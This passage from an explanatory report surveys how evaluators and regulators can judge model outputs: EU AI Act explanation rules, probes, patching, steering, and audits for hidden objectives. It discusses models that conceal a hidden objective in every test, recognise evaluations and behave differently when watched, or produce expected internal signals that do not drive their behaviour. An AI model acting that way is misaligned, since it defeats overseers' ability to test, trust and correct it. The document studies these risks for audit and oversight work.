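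## What can an evaluator or regulator conclude from such a record?

Developers can investigate a transcript with any tool they have, but a regulator or a person affected by a model's output depends on what others must disclose. Two articles of the EU's AI Act are relevant to explaining a model's output, and neither requires attention maps, activations or any other internal measurement.

### What the AI Act asks for

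Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Seth and Sankarapu note that overseers must be able to "correctly interpret" the output, but that the article doesn't specify how faithful an interpretation must be or how to verify it. They argue that a heatmap could satisfy this wording without supporting any strong claim about the model.

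Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, citing delays in technical standards and national oversight arrangements. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

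Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly harms their interests. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank might explain that a model scored a loan application from the applicant's income and debts, that the score fell below a threshold, and that an employee then rejected it. The bank can give this explanation without activations, which it could not collect if another company runs the model.

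The general start date for Article 86 was 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply only from December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations of AI decisions must enable people to challenge those decisions effectively. For that purpose, a statement such as "the system would have approved the loan if your debts had been €2,000 lower" is more useful than most internal measurements. The applicant can dispute the debt figure, and the bank can test the statement by running the system again.

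### The case for requiring internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu discuss a harder kind of claim, such as that a model has no hidden objective. They argue that laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence of such claims, and that behavioural tests cannot supply it. A model that conceals an objective in every test gives the same responses as a model without one. They accept that behavioural tests can show other things, such as that a model has a capability or that its bias stays within a limit.

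Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the model would conceal it perfectly, passing 1,000 tests leaves the probability at 5%. If the model would reveal it in one test out of 1,000, it has only a 37% chance of passing them all, and the probability after 1,000 passes is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.37}{0.05 \times 0.37 + 0.95} \approx 1.9\% .$$

Behavioural tests provide some evidence against an objective that the model conceals imperfectly, but nobody knows how often the model would reveal it. Internal evidence has a similar problem. If a probe detects half of all hidden objectives and raises false alarms on 1% of other models, a negative result lowers a 5% probability of a hidden objective to about 2.6%. But to calculate this, the auditor would have to know the probe's detection rate for a kind of objective that nobody may have seen before.

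Seth and Sankarapu cite a study of reasoning models in which a probe showed that the models' intention to refuse dropped sharply partway through the reasoning, before the final output. They also cite a contest in which teams with interpretability tools uncovered a hidden objective more successfully than a team without access to the training data. The contest is weaker evidence for the tools, because access to the data could explain the difference. In the trial with Claude Haiku 3.5, searching the right documents was enough to find the cause.

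They propose a pilot in which a developer makes a specific claim, for example that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The developer supports the claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on new scenarios
- a patching experiment in which removing the identified components lowers the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations
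- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training

An independent verifier repeats the work in a secure computing environment that keeps the weights secret, then publishes the outcome even if the results do not reproduce.

This would be a good test of whether outsiders can reproduce internal measurements. However, ordinary tests can already check whether a model refuses such requests, so success would not show that the methods can rule out a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that interpretability is not mature enough to do this alone. They also warn that a developer could train a model to produce the expected signals without those signals controlling its behaviour. They consider probes and small patching experiments feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but say full patching is not yet feasible for models with 405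 billion or more.

### The case for judging tools by their results

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, argues that researchers should judge internal tools by whether they help with a concrete task. His team at Google DeepMind had previously aimed to reverse-engineer models in detail. One of his main examples is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests but was very good at recognising them as tests. The researchers took the difference between activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluations as tests, which made them informative again without requiring a full account of how it recognised them.

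Nanda's team came to a similar view after working in 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which were good at suggesting unexpected explanations but did worse than simpler methods on known concepts. He argues for concrete tasks because researchers can easily fool themselves, and a measurable result makes this harder. He also accepts methods that don't use the model's internals. For example, if a model put a security flaw in important monitoring code, its developer would need to know whether the model was confused before deciding how to respond. Nanda considers this a good problem for interpretability researchers even if they solve it by other means.

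The closest available task to explaining a single stored response is predicting how it would change if the prompt changed. The tools in Bazzani and Mossing's report did no better on that task than the transcript alone, so by Nanda's standard an evaluator would need a better result to justify using such a tool to explain individual responses. Steering has a clearer use, since it can show whether a whole evaluation's score depends on the model recognising a test. But the evaluator still has to check that steering did not merely stop the model from mentioning tests or change its behaviour in unrelated ways.

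### The case for treating readings as hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend a more limited role for NLAs, as a source of hypotheses to check by other methods. A tool can be wrong most of the time and still be useful for this. If an NLA produces ten explanations, one is correct and each takes an hour to check, the investigator finds the cause within ten hours. This worked for the replies in the wrong language. However, a hypothesis about a hidden objective might stay unconfirmed, because there may be no other evidence to check it against.

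### Where the three views conflict

The views are compatible in most cases. They conflict when internal readings are the only evidence of a hidden objective. Under Seth and Sankarapu's proposal, an evaluator would give weight to the results of a probe, a patching experiment and a training comparison if they agreed. Nanda's approach implies that these results should count only if the same methods had worked on similar cases with known answers. An evaluator following Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' advice would record a hypothesis and keep looking for independent evidence.

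A blind trial could help decide between them. Researchers would plant hidden objectives in some models, train those models to behave normally in every test available to the auditors, and mix them with ordinary models. Some auditors would have only the models' responses, while others would also have the weights. Both groups would have equal time and computing power, and the trial would compare the hidden objectives each group missed and the ordinary models it wrongly flagged.

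*AuditBench* is a step towards this, and its results favour methods that do not use the model's internals. But varied prompts could bring out many of the hidden behaviours it tests, so those results may not hold for behaviours that no prompt brings out. Planted objectives may also be unusually easy to read from activations, as Anthropic cautioned about its sleeper agents.

Seth and Sankarapu say they would change their minds if, over the next two to three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without using internal evidence. They would also change their minds if pilots showed that their three kinds of internal evidence were no better than well-designed behavioural tests at distinguishing aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones.

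### Do heatmaps improve people's judgement?

A measurement in a record is useful only if it helps the people who read it. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether heatmaps of images help people. They chose a bird-classification network because earlier studies had found that heatmaps for image classifiers correspond well to the features that matter. This made poor faithfulness a less likely reason if the heatmaps failed to help.

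Researchers randomly assigned 180 people with no background in machine learning to nine groups. All the groups saw images and a neural network's predictions. Five groups also saw heatmaps, each made by a different method, and three saw other kinds of explanation, such as what would have to change in the image for the network to name another species. The ninth group saw no explanation. Participants then predicted which images the network would classify correctly.

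The study's measure of trust distinguishes good judgement from general confidence. Justified positive trust is the share of the network's correct classifications that a participant expected to be correct. Justified negative trust is the share of its errors that the participant expected to be errors. Suppose a heatmap makes people expect success on 90% of images instead of 80%, whether or not the network is right. Positive trust rises from 80% to 90%, but negative trust falls from 20% to 10%. The study bases its measure of reliance on the sum of the two, which does not change.

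Trust and reliance in the heatmap groups did not differ significantly from those in the group without explanations. Two of the other methods did significantly better, one using concepts such as stripes and the other showing how a changed image would lead to a different prediction. Participants rated the usefulness of the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and that of the three alternatives between 6.1 and 7.4. Heatmaps also did not help people tell a more reliable network from a less reliable one.

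These results are suggestive but limited. If the groups were equal in size, each had 20 people. Comparing groups that small reliably detects only large differences, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The heatmaps also marked regions of images and did not come from a language model's attention heads.

An evaluator could adapt the design to the sweater record. Some reviewers would see the real attention map for "pantry", some would see a map with its weights shuffled, and some would see no map. All would predict how the model answers the question about Noah. The real map would not be informing reviewers if both kinds of map made them more confident but no more accurate than reviewers who saw no map.

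### Proposed standards for interpretability claims

Several groups have proposed standards that would make such claims easier to check. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues call for guidelines that an auditor could apply to any interpretability study, but do not offer a finished set. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. They also propose a system that would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If a later study refuted an assumption, a reader could see which claims depended on it.

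Their initial guidelines pair common mistakes with checks:

| Mistake | Check |
|---|---|
| Choosing favourable examples | Test random or complete sets of data and report failures |
| Omitting a baseline | Repeat the method on a random model or with shuffled labels |
| Treating a probe's accuracy as evidence of a cause | Follow the probe with an intervention |
| Relying on one contrast prompt for patching | Use several kinds of prompt and report how the result varies |
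| Assuming that a feature always detects its concept | Look for cases where the concept is present but the feature is inactive |

They cite a precedent from biology, a reporting standard that specifies the minimum information needed to interpret and reproduce a type of gene-activity experiment. They also warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, so passing one should be only part of an assessment.

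Barez and colleagues propose a more detailed framework with five dimensions. The table's last column applies each dimension to a record that contains the sentence "the model refused because it detected a test".

| Dimension | What it measures | Possible test of the refusal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match the effects of interventions | Compare probe scores with the effect of removing the probe's direction on many prompts |
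| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified parts explain | Count the refusals that remain after the removal |
| Stability | Whether the result survives changes that should not matter | Reword the prompt and retrain the probe with other random seeds |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific | Remove the direction, add it to other prompts, and check for effects on unrelated refusals |
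| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people predict or correct the model | Ask reviewers which similar prompts the model will refuse, with and without the explanation |

The basic quantity for several of these tests is the effect of an intervention on one prompt $x$:

$$s(S, x) = M(x) - M(x \text{ with } S \text{ replaced}),$$

where $S$ is the chosen part of the model and $M$ is a score, such as the probability of refusal. Most of the framework's measures average this over many prompts, so a record of one response also needs the value for its own prompt.

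Barez and colleagues acknowledge that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary and that testing all five dimensions may require too many resources for large studies. An evaluator with thousands of records could apply the full framework to the probe once, then run only the interventions and rewordings on the few responses that need explaining.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), which reviews 373 studies, recommends that researchers validate internal indicators before treating them as safety metrics, and that they report different kinds of evidence separately instead of merging them into one safety score. In an evaluation record, a probe's reading should therefore have its own field and should not alter the grade.

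### Rewriting a claim about one refusal

Suppose a multiple-choice item asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and an open model refuses to answer. A probe for evaluation awareness gives a high score, so the evaluator writes "the model refused because it detected a test". This sentence gives the reason for the response, but the evidence shows at most that some information about tests was present. A better entry might read as follows, with invented numbers:

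| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | In 200 new runs of the stored prompt with the original settings, the model refused 120 times (60%). |
| Measurement | A linear probe trained to separate test items from ordinary messages scored 0.97 at the last token of the prompt, after layer 30. |
| Control for format | The probe also flagged 7% of ordinary messages rewritten as multiple-choice questions. |
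| Intervention | Removing the activation's component along the probe's direction reduced refusals to 70 out of 200 (35%). On five rewordings, the reduction ranged from 18 to 29 percentage points. |
| Controls for the intervention | Subtracting random vectors of the same length left the refusal rate between 56% and 63%. Removing the probe's direction on plainly harmful requests changed the refusal rate only from 98% to 97%. |
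| Conclusion | Information along this direction made refusal more likely on this prompt. |
| Remaining alternatives | The direction may represent exam-like wording or an unusual request, not a judgement that someone is testing the model. The model also refuses in about a third of runs without it, so the stored refusal may have had another cause. |

The control on harmful requests matters because suppressing a direction that promoted refusal in general would also have reduced refusals in the first experiment. The evaluator would then have mistaken part of the model's refusal mechanism for test awareness.

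With these numbers, the probability that the stored refusal depended on the direction is at least

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.35}{0.60} \approx 42\% .$$

The 25-point reduction is an estimate with a standard error of about 5 points. It measures only the information's influence, not whether "detected a test" describes that information correctly.

The rewordings can't settle that question if they all keep the multiple-choice format. Barez and colleagues measure consistency across rewordings as 1 minus the variance of the effects divided by the mean of their squares. If the five reductions were 18, 22, 25, 27 and 29 points, the score would be 0.98 out of 1, but it would be just as high if the model were responding only to the format. A more informative test would keep the format but give it an ordinary purpose, for example by having the user say the question comes from a workplace safety quiz. If refusals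 remained as common and removing the direction still reduced them, the format or wording would be a better explanation than a belief about being tested.

A regulator would probably care more about the model's behaviour in ordinary use than about this refusal. If recognising a test makes the model refuse more often, the evaluation may overstate how often it refuses dangerous requests from real users. One entry cannot show by how much, so the developer would have to repeat the whole evaluation with the direction removed and report both refusal rates, along with the results of the same controls.

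The regulator would also need someone independent to reproduce the result. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the inference. Rewording the claim can correct an unsupported inference, but an independent check requires access to the weights, the stored tokens and the probe. The AI Act's two provisions on interpretation and explanation do not guarantee that access.
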